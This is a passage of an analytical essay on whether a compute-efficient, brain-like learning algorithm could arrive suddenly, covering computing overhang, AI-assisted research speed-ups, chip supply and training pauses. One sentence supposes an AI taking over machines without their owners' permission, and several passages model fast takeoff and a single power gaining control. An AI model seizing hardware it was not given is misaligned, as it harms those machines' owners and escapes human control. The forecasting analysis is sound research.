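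Knoche's pattern fits the methods people know, but it weakens Byrnes's argument less, because any imagining and replaying that a child's brain does is already part of its 6 × 10^22 FLOP. To show that the total must be much higher, a critic has to show either that the brain performs far more than 10^14 FLOP/s or that chips need more operations to do the same work. Byrnes says his main reason for expecting low compute is his estimate of what the brain computes, not data efficiency.

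Byrnes's figure also assumes an efficient version of the algorithm. Greenblatt expects the first versions to be much less efficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. On Byrnes's numbers, that would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, again close to the compute used in today's training runs. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

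## Whether such an algorithm could still be undiscovered

For Byrnes to be right, there must be a learning algorithm far more efficient than today's, and thousands of well-funded researchers must have missed it. The human brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not how likely researchers are to have overlooked it for this long or how much compute they would need to find it.

### Why valuable technologies rarely jump

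The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that technologies people badly want seldom arrive all at once. People first build a crude version, which is valuable enough that investors pay for a better one, and by the time an excellent version exists, a slightly worse one has been on sale for a while. By this reasoning, somebody will have a partial version of the brain's algorithm before anybody has all of it. Even a learner that needed a tenth as much data as today's models, rather than a hundred-thousandth, would be worth a fortune, and companies would probably combine it with language models instead of waiting for the rest.

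In a 2020 review, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. It found ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century's progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin. The researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so ten in 40 overstates how common jumps are. Several of the ten, such as a giant steamship of 1858, also came from a decision to build something enormous rather than from a new idea.

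The ceramic is the best parallel for Byrnes's argument. Physicists had wanted such a material for decades, its ingredients were ordinary, and many laboratories could have mixed them. The record was 23 kelvin until 1986, when a related ceramic reached about 35 kelvin. The jump to 93 kelvin came less than a year later. A weaker version did come first, as Christiano's pattern predicts, but the improvement was much faster than an investor or a regulator would have liked.

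Byrnes concedes that such jumps are rare for technologies with a lot of money at stake. His examples of ideas that could have come many years earlier are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. Suitcases and baseball bats are weak evidence, since few clever people were working on either. Bitcoin is stronger evidence, because programmers had been trying to make digital cash since the 1980s.

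An example from AI is AlexNet, which three researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012 on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. In that year's main image recognition contest, its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Christiano could fairly claim this case too, because a crude version had existed for years. Networks of the same type had been reading handwritten cheques since the 1990s, though most researchers had ignored them.

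How strongly a failed search suggests that no such algorithm exists also depends on whether people could run the right experiments. By Byrnes's figures, a human lifetime of learning takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which cost about $90,000 in 2024. If the price of compute had halved every 2.5 years until then, the rate Cotra assumed for later years, the same run would have cost about $23 million in 2004. Hardly anyone could have tried a brain-like algorithm at full size until recently. But an algorithm that good should show some promise in small runs, which people have been doing for a long time.

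### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In 2025 Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had proved it, despite the million-dollar prize and lasting fame on offer. He suggested that the proof might still not be intricate, since many proofs that took a great deal of work to find look elegant in hindsight.

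On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, volunteers ran it through several independent checkers and certified that it is correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

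This helps Byrnes's argument in one respect. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to find a proof that existed, so a long failed search is weaker evidence against a solution existing than it seems.

The proof, at about 17 million lines of code, doesn't look like a simple idea that everyone had overlooked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, nobody could have found this particular proof in 1960. A learning algorithm may likewise depend on tools or discoveries that researchers have only just acquired or don't have yet.

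The length of the first version is poor evidence of how complicated the proof has to be, though. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he had made it long partly as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it still assumes thirteen intermediate claims without proof. An elegant proof may exist, but nobody has written one down yet.

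How the proof was found matters as much as its length. Byrnes imagined a critic saying that companies would have solved the problem if they had spent billions of dollars on it, and he replied that maybe they would have and maybe not. Finding the proof took an expert several months of guiding Claude, which comes from a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute. This is evidence for the critic's view, and it fits badly with Byrnes's expectation that language models will help researchers find the new algorithm in much the same way that search engines and programming libraries do.

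### An algorithm that theorists thought impossible

A second result from late 2026 is a closer comparison because it concerns an algorithm. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables apiece. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods do better, but for about 25 years most theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant c above zero:

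worst-case time for 3-SAT ≥ 2^(c × n)

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation, a day apart. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method, discovered by an internal Claude model, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. On large enough puzzles it therefore takes fewer than 2^(c × n) steps, whatever the value of c. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported simpler proofs within days. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. They had a good deal of help from ChatGPT, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

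So a community of experts can be confident for decades that a certain kind of algorithm doesn't exist, and be wrong. This is a reason not to doubt Byrnes solely on the grounds that leading researchers would have noticed a better learning algorithm by now.

The new algorithm is useless in practice, however. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer, the algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search. The later proofs are shorter, but a shorter proof doesn't necessarily give a faster program.

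Gwern made the general point years earlier in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Results of this type describe how the worst case grows with the size of the input, and they leave out the constant factors that determine how long a program takes on a real machine. A problem can be easier or harder in practice than such a result suggests. While theorists believed that 3-SAT took exponential time, engineers routinely solved related logic puzzles with a couple of million conditions, and in extreme cases more than a hundred million. They could do this because puzzles that come from real problems are rarely the worst case.

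Byrnes's argument depends on a large saving at one particular size, that of a human brain. The refutation establishes a saving only as the size goes to infinity, which is irrelevant to his argument. The 3-SAT result shows that experts can misjudge what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a thousandfold saving on a problem that people care about.

Two companies with similar tools reached the same result at almost the same time, after 25 years in which nobody had. This suggests that if finding a missing algorithm takes better AI researchers, several large companies may find it at about the same time, and an unknown group with ten graphics cards is less likely to be first.

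### Whether discovery takes large computers

An algorithm that needs little compute could still take a lot of compute to find. Josephson argues that this has usually been the case. He says the advances that helped language models most needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, because their benefit grows with the size of the training run.

The three main examples don't support this. Researchers first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used to train a leading model today. The larger model in the original transformer paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half days on eight graphics cards. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours, for around $14 at the 2024 price.

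Josephson's experiments don't settle the question either. Multi-query attention was the only scale-dependent change in them, and he and his colleagues measured whether it reduced training compute. But multi-query attention is meant to save memory when a finished model generates text, and an engineer can calculate that saving for a large model without training one.

The answer depends on whether small runs reveal gains that will be large in bigger runs, and sometimes they clearly do. Gundlach and colleagues could already see the transformer's lead over the LSTM growing in their small runs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But an improvement as large as the transformer is easy to notice at any scale, and companies may now depend on smaller improvements that only show up in big runs. The versions of these methods in current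 models have also benefited from years of larger experiments.

The cost of finding an algorithm includes the failed runs as well as the successful one. Testing 1,000 ideas at 10^19 FLOP each would take 10^22 FLOP, or about $14,000. Many university groups could afford that, so for ideas that can be tested at this scale, a shortage of good ideas and researchers' time limits the search well before compute does. But if an algorithm looks unimpressive until it has trained on the equivalent of a childhood's experience, each test would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and 1,000 attempts would cost around $90 million. Byrnes expects researchers to find the algorithm by playing with toy models, which requires it to show promise early. That assumption is one of the least examined parts of his argument.

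### How far researchers can replace compute

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input to production can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. If K is compute, L is research labour and both equal 1 today:

pace of algorithmic progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and compute stand in for each other. When ρ is negative, each is a bottleneck for the other. If labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the term with L shrinks to nothing and the pace levels off:

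highest possible pace = 2^(−1/ρ) × K

The ceiling is proportional to compute, so the formula also gives a limit for a group that has only 1% as much.

| ρ | Highest pace with today's compute | Highest pace with 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 0.02 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 0.06 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 0.3 times |
| −0.15 | about 100 times | about the same as today's |
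| −0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Epoch AI used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, a small group could never keep up with a large company, no matter how many brilliant people it had. Estimates from the rest of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that these figures carry over. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, but AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers get smarter or think faster. Finally, factories find ways round a shortage of equipment given enough time, and estimates over longer periods are closer to zero.

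Holding K fixed is also a problem because researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Forethought answers that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those experiments because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips.

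Forethought puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because a ceiling below 10 or even 30 times today's pace seems implausibly low. It bases that judgement on thinking through what abundant researchers could do and on conversations with people in the field, and it accepts that a sceptic could believe in the low ceiling. It gives a 10–40% chance that AI systems could at some point raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware.

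The formula probably overstates the disadvantage of small groups searching outside language models, because it treats all research as one activity with one value of ρ. People who work on toy models have little compute, but each of their experiments also uses little.

### What AI researchers add

Until recently nobody could test any of this, because AI did little research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

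METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

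The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be to double the overall pace of progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally and ρ is 0, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must grow four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. In July, Kwa (2026) had inferred a gain of more than twofold from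 Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

These numbers constrain ρ only weakly. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before and compute has stayed on its old trend, the formula requires 6 times as much research labour if ρ is 0, 8 times if it is −0.2, and 11 times if it is −0.4. Nobody can measure research labour well enough to tell these apart. A 2.5-fold acceleration rules out only the most pessimistic values, since at −1 the pace could never more than double. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4, even those values remain possible.

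The benchmarks in METR's study also mostly have clear right answers, whereas someone looking for a new kind of learning algorithm has no score to improve at first. Still, the 3-SAT result shows that AI can come up with a new algorithm when a computer can check the work, and running a learning algorithm on small problems is a fairly good check. Faster research should therefore lead to an efficient algorithm sooner, if one exists. It should also make the companies with the best AI researchers more likely to find it. Byrnes says he isn't sure this matters, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever or whatever makes it.

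### Small systems that matched large ones

If people with little compute can find ways to save a lot of it, some of them should already have found a few. The most striking possible examples come from ARC-AGI, a test in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver must work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair.

Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* in 2025. It has 27 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, split between two linked networks, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. The model revises its answer many times before outputting it. The researchers trained it on roughly a thousand examples and no text, and it scored 40% on the public version of the test, ahead of some leading language models of the time.

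ARC Prize, which runs the test, then examined the model and tested its components separately. The model scored 32% on puzzles that the researchers hadn't seen. An ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well as the two linked networks, so the brain-inspired design contributed little. Most of the benefit came from revising the answer repeatedly. The model had also trained on worked examples from the puzzles it later had to solve, and it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

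Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) therefore removed nearly everything except the loop. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on the same public test and 8% on a harder successor. Training takes about three days on four H100s, or at most 10^21 FLOP. Neither model learned from a larger one, so the reduction in compute is real, but both models are narrow. A language model that does worse on these puzzles can also write a contract or find a bug, and most of its training compute went toward abilities like these.

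DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose model. It performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for Llama. Much of the twelvefold difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A small part comes from distillation, since DeepSeek used one of its own reasoning models to help train V3 in the last stage. The company's widely repeated cost figure of $5.6 million covers the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Although V3 took little compute compared with its rivals, it still took ten times as much as GPT-3.

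The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024, works at a far smaller scale. Contestants race to train a language model to a fixed error on eight H100s. The record time fell from 45 minutes at the start to under three minutes by January 2025. Some of the gain comes from using the chips better and some from tuning to this one target, but a good part comes from general improvements. The nanochat program that matched GPT-2 is related to this work.

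Jordan and others developed Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's parameters, through the speedrun, using runs of less than 10^19 FLOP. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI added a fix to keep training stable and used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, in a run about 400,000 times as large. So a few enthusiasts with eight chips can find something that improves the largest models. Moonshot estimated that Muon cuts the training compute needed by about half, far less than the thousandfold reduction that Byrnes hopes nobody finds.

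## Computing overhang: what the term means and what would follow from one

A computing overhang is a situation in which far more hardware exists than a new algorithm needs. There would be one if somebody found a learning algorithm that needed a thousandth of today's compute, because the world already has tens of millions of AI chips. People who expect an overhang usually expect AI to become powerful very suddenly, since huge numbers of copies of the new system could run on existing chips.

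### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a reply to Moravec and others who forecast AI from the price of hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarizes their forecast: cheap hardware would outperform the brain within a few decades and software for human-level AI would follow within another two, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step about software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right about software.

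Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their answer. If the software is easy, somebody builds human-level AI as soon as the hardware allows, on one of the largest computers in the world. That leaves hardly any computing power for more copies, and further growth has to wait for more chips. If the software takes decades longer, chips keep improving, so when the program works, its owners can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. AI would therefore arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for AI that is both late and gradual.

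The size of the surplus depends on how long the software takes:

growth in compute per dollar = 2^(delay ÷ halving time of the price)

A 20-year delay multiplies the compute a fixed budget can buy by 2^8 = 256 if the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. The factor is about 10,000 if the price halves every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law.

Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Sandberg took this as evidence that software was the slow part. He suspected that research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the results of the last, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand working for ten.

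Salamon (2011) used the same reasoning to argue that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AIs may be able to run much faster than people. Sandberg had written of a "hardware overhang", which Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon called a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They pointed out that copies of an AI could soon outnumber people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to many more readers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his basic formula:

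rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can make its system much more powerful just by buying more machines. Bostrom thought going from human-level AI to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades.

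### One ratio, several meanings

An overhang is easiest to think of as a ratio:

overhang = hardware available ÷ hardware needed

The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several definitions of the term and recommends avoiding it or defining it every time.

| Meaning | Hardware available | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware waiting for an algorithm | Every chip that could switch to the new system | Enough to train or run it |
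| Copies | The cluster that trained a model | Enough to run one copy |
| Development held back | The largest training run that developers could quickly carry out | The largest they have carried out |

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the idea of hardware being available before the algorithm that would use it. It also describes the opposite case, where the software comes first and powerful AI systems stay rare for a while because the hardware to run them is still expensive. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is about cases where development is held back, for example by a law that limits training compute.

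Some people also use "overhang" for abilities that an existing model has but nobody has yet drawn out. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 after a change in the software around it. This kind of overhang needs no spare hardware, so the ratio doesn't apply.

The forum post's author asked friends what the term meant, and they most often answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. This definition compares today's hardware with the lowest value that R, the compute requirement, could ever reach, which may depend on algorithms that nobody will ever find. A commenter replied that the useful question is how likely people are to find such an algorithm soon. That seems right, but it means that any estimate of the overhang's size depends on a guess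 about future research and can't be made from the amount of hardware alone.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

The copies version is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a training run uses 10^26 FLOP and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain. If a human-level system needs that much, the same cluster could run about 12,000 of them on the day training ends. At Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, it could run 120,000. The real numbers would be lower, because chips spend more time waiting for memory when they generate output step by step.

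For an ordinary language model, the number of parameters cancels out. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and running takes 2, so:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could then process about 10 million tokens a second with that model. That is enough to run about 2 million copies at 5 tokens a second, roughly as fast as an adult reads, or 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second.

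Memory limits could reduce these numbers drastically. Supplying 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s takes about 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, and together they have about 2,400 terabytes of memory. If each system needed 100 terabytes of its own, one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the cluster could hold only 24. Copies of today's language models avoid this problem because they can share one set of parameters, but brain-like systems that each kept learning from their own experience might not be able to.

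A reader commenting at AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 GPUs and could run on about eight. The reader added that the gap widens as models grow, because the compute needed for training rises faster than the compute needed to run them. Any model that takes much more compute to train than to run produces this sort of overhang, even without a late discovery. Another commenter at AI Impacts explained that this matters because a single training run can create a capability nobody had before, and anyone with the model's parameters can then run many copies.

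A small-compute breakthrough would produce much less of this kind of overhang. Byrnes imagines training on about ten H100s, which at top speed could run only 100 systems at 10^14 FLOP/s each. The surplus would be in all the other chips in the world, so the ratio would be enormous if "overhang" counted those chips too.

### Whether the hardware would be waiting

The argument that an overhang would make AI abrupt has four premises:

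1. The algorithm arrives late, when hardware is already much better than it needs.
2. There is plenty of that hardware.
3. People can redirect it to the new system quickly.
4. More hardware makes the new system much more capable.

If all four are true, capability jumps soon after the discovery.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion disputed the premise about timing, arguing that if hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly make up for bad software, a project that reaches human level should already be using a lot of it. Researchers would have used the extra machines to get more out of weaker programs, and so reached human level sooner, with less hardware to spare.

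The same participant made a similar point about Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI could improve very quickly by reading the whole internet. The participant asked why an AI that reads so fast wouldn't have read most of it already, while still learning to read. Language models have since proved the participant right by reading much of the web long before anyone called them human-level, so a large part of that potential jump has already happened.

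In defence, another participant suggested that the right algorithm might be so different from ordinary machine learning that it wouldn't work at all until it suddenly did. But then the abruptness would come from the algorithm, and we would still need an explanation of why its discovery would be abrupt. Spare hardware isn't a reason to expect a sudden discovery, though it would make one matter more.

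The first working version might also be inefficient. If running it took 1,000 times Byrnes's figure (the factor Greenblatt suggested for training), or 10^17 FLOP/s, the cluster in the example could run about 120 copies instead of 120,000. The number of copies would then rise over months or years as researchers made the program more efficient.

AI systems might shorten that period by doing the research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the fact that each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Even if the first systems were inefficient, AI capabilities could then rise very fast, but the speed would depend on how quickly AI can improve algorithms, which is a separate claim from the one about hardware.

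### How much hardware exists and who could use it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips add up to more than 15 million H100 equivalents. These chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the total would now be around 36 million H100 equivalents.

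Epoch AI counts an H100 equivalent as about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice the chip's 16-bit speed. So:

(3.6 × 10^7) × (2 × 10^15) ≈ 7 × 10^22 operations per second

At 40% of top speed, that leaves about 3 × 10^22. If 8-bit numbers are precise enough, the world's chips could run the following:

| Speed one system needs | Systems the world's AI chips could run |
|---|---|
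| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 300 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith, more likely than not enough) | 30 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's machinery) | 300,000 |
| 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s (limit from Landauer's principle) | 4 |

Hardware is clearly plentiful under the lower estimates, but there is barely any surplus under the highest. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters much more here than uncertainty about the number of chips.

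These chips are already in use. *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply, so anyone who wanted to run the new system would have to take capacity from somebody else. They could probably afford to. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimated for an H100 equivalent in 2024, a system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would cost about $5 an hour if it ran at 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed, which is less than nearly all skilled professionals earn. The price would rise as more buyers competed. Bostrom expected competition to raise the cost of one more digital worker to roughly what that worker could earn, in which case the owners of the chips would collect much of the gain.

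According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them had the algorithm, it could reassign a large amount of hardware on its own, although it would have to break or buy out customer contracts. A small group would have to rent chips, and a sudden order for a million of them would be hard to keep secret.

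Computing capacity normally moves between users fairly slowly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share therefore rose by only about a third that year, even with investors eager to fund it. A human-level system that cost $5 an hour to run would create a much stronger incentive to shift hardware to it, and renting existing chips takes far less time than building data centres. Large amounts of hardware could plausibly switch within weeks or months. A switch within hours seems less plausible, unless the AI took over machines without their owners' permission.

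### Whether more hardware means a jump

Spare hardware can provide more copies of an AI, faster copies or larger systems, and each helps in a different way. A hundred thousand copies of a competent engineer could do a lot of engineering, but they might be no better than one copy at having a particular insight. Faster copies help with work that has to happen in sequence, up to a point. *Superintelligence 6* mentions an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought wouldn't speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

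Training a larger system could raise the quality of its thinking, but how much depends on how the new algorithm scales. Language models improve smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute. An algorithm that imitates the brain might do the same, or it might level off. Researchers can't measure how it scales until they find it.

An overhang also provides only a one-time gain, as another participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion pointed out. Once the new system is running on all the available chips, further growth has to come from new chips or better software. Even so, a 10,000-fold increase in the number of human-level workers would be an enormous change.

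Sandberg thought an abrupt arrival would be dangerous because governments would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and whoever was first would gain a lot by cutting corners. *Superintelligence 27*, the guide to a later chapter, reports that Bostrom had a more mixed view. He thought a larger overhang would leave less time to respond and give small, less careful projects a better chance. But it would make a single power more likely to end up in control, which he considered an advantage because it would avoid conflict between rivals. On balance, he thought faster progress in hardware was probably bad for the world.

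### What chess engines show

Chess provides the best measurement of an overhang, because players have precise ratings and old hardware is easy to simulate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It ran on 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built for chess.

In 2020 a chess enthusiast estimated how much hardware a modern engine would have needed to beat Kasparov. The enthusiast limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could search per move, and had it play about 10,000 simulated games against slower versions of itself and older engines. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 70 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 runs at that speed, so a desktop computer on sale three years before the match would probably have been enough. The enthusiast put the overhang at two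 to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

Stockfish never ran on a real 486, and the test gave it a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in such a machine. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor, and a large network may not run on one at all. Even at twice the compute, it could have beaten Kasparov on a 1997 home computer. But nobody at the time could have trained the network, which learned by playing a vast number of games against itself. The experiment measures only the hardware needed to run a finished program, and producing the program is the harder part for neural networks.

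A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, reversed the test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over those years, so better algorithms accounted for 50–70% of the improvement, at least in fast games.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gives a made-up example in which a new engine beats an old one with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up. Programmers design engines for the machines of their own time, so each engine does worse on the other's hardware. The test on old hardware is the relevant one for an overhang, because it shows what a new algorithm could have done with the machines people already had.

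Yet this overhang did not cause a sudden jump in chess performance. By 1994, desktop computers were powerful enough to beat Kasparov with the right software, but programmers found the necessary improvements one at a time over the next two decades and used each as soon as it worked, so chess engines improved fairly steadily. Because algorithms keep improving, there is almost always an overhang in hindsight, but it leads to a sudden change only if much of the improvement arrives at once.

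### Overhang or steady use in deep learning

AlexNet is the clearest case of deep learning using hardware that was already on sale, since it ran on two gaming graphics cards of a kind any computer shop sold. Its effects on the wider world took much longer to appear than the jump in image recognition.

Since then, developers have mostly used the hardware they could afford and then ordered more. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Companies bought this hardware after the new software appeared, and they would have had little reason to buy so much if they had already had enough suitable chips.

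The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers must therefore have had some room to use a larger share of the available hardware for a single training run, and they did so over several years. They still have some room to increase that share. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100 equivalents. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, these could do 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times as much as Grok 4 used, but only if Anthropic stopped using them to serve customers and run experiments.

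So the deep learning era looks much more like steady use of compute than like an overhang. That is evidence against an abrupt jump from language models, whose developers already use extra compute as soon as they get it. It is much weaker evidence about an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, because the chips bought for language models could run that algorithm too. If the work were divided perfectly among all those chips, they would perform the 6 × 10^22 FLOP in Byrnes's estimate of a human lifetime in about two seconds.

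## What pauses and compute limits would do

Some people conclude from estimates of the compute AI needs that delaying AI is dangerous, because hardware accumulates in the meantime and progress afterwards is more abrupt. Others draw the opposite policy lesson, that governments can contain dangerous AI by limiting training compute. Both conclusions depend on how much compute a dangerous system needs and how fast that amount falls.

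### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known case against delay in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay from February 2023. He sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and by whether AI improves slowly or quickly after that. He thought soon and slow was the safest combination, and that shorter timelines were more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". The essay bases its advice on the same argument Sandberg made in 2010.

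A pause could produce a jump even if nobody finds a new kind of algorithm. Suppose a treaty freezes the size of the largest training run for two years. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and algorithms have been improving perhaps threefold. When the treaty ends, a developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could train with 2.6² × 3² ≈ 61 times as much effective compute. The size of the jump depends on what the treaty leaves alone:

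| What keeps growing during a two-year pause | Rise in effective compute by the end |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 61-fold |
| Algorithms only | 9-fold |
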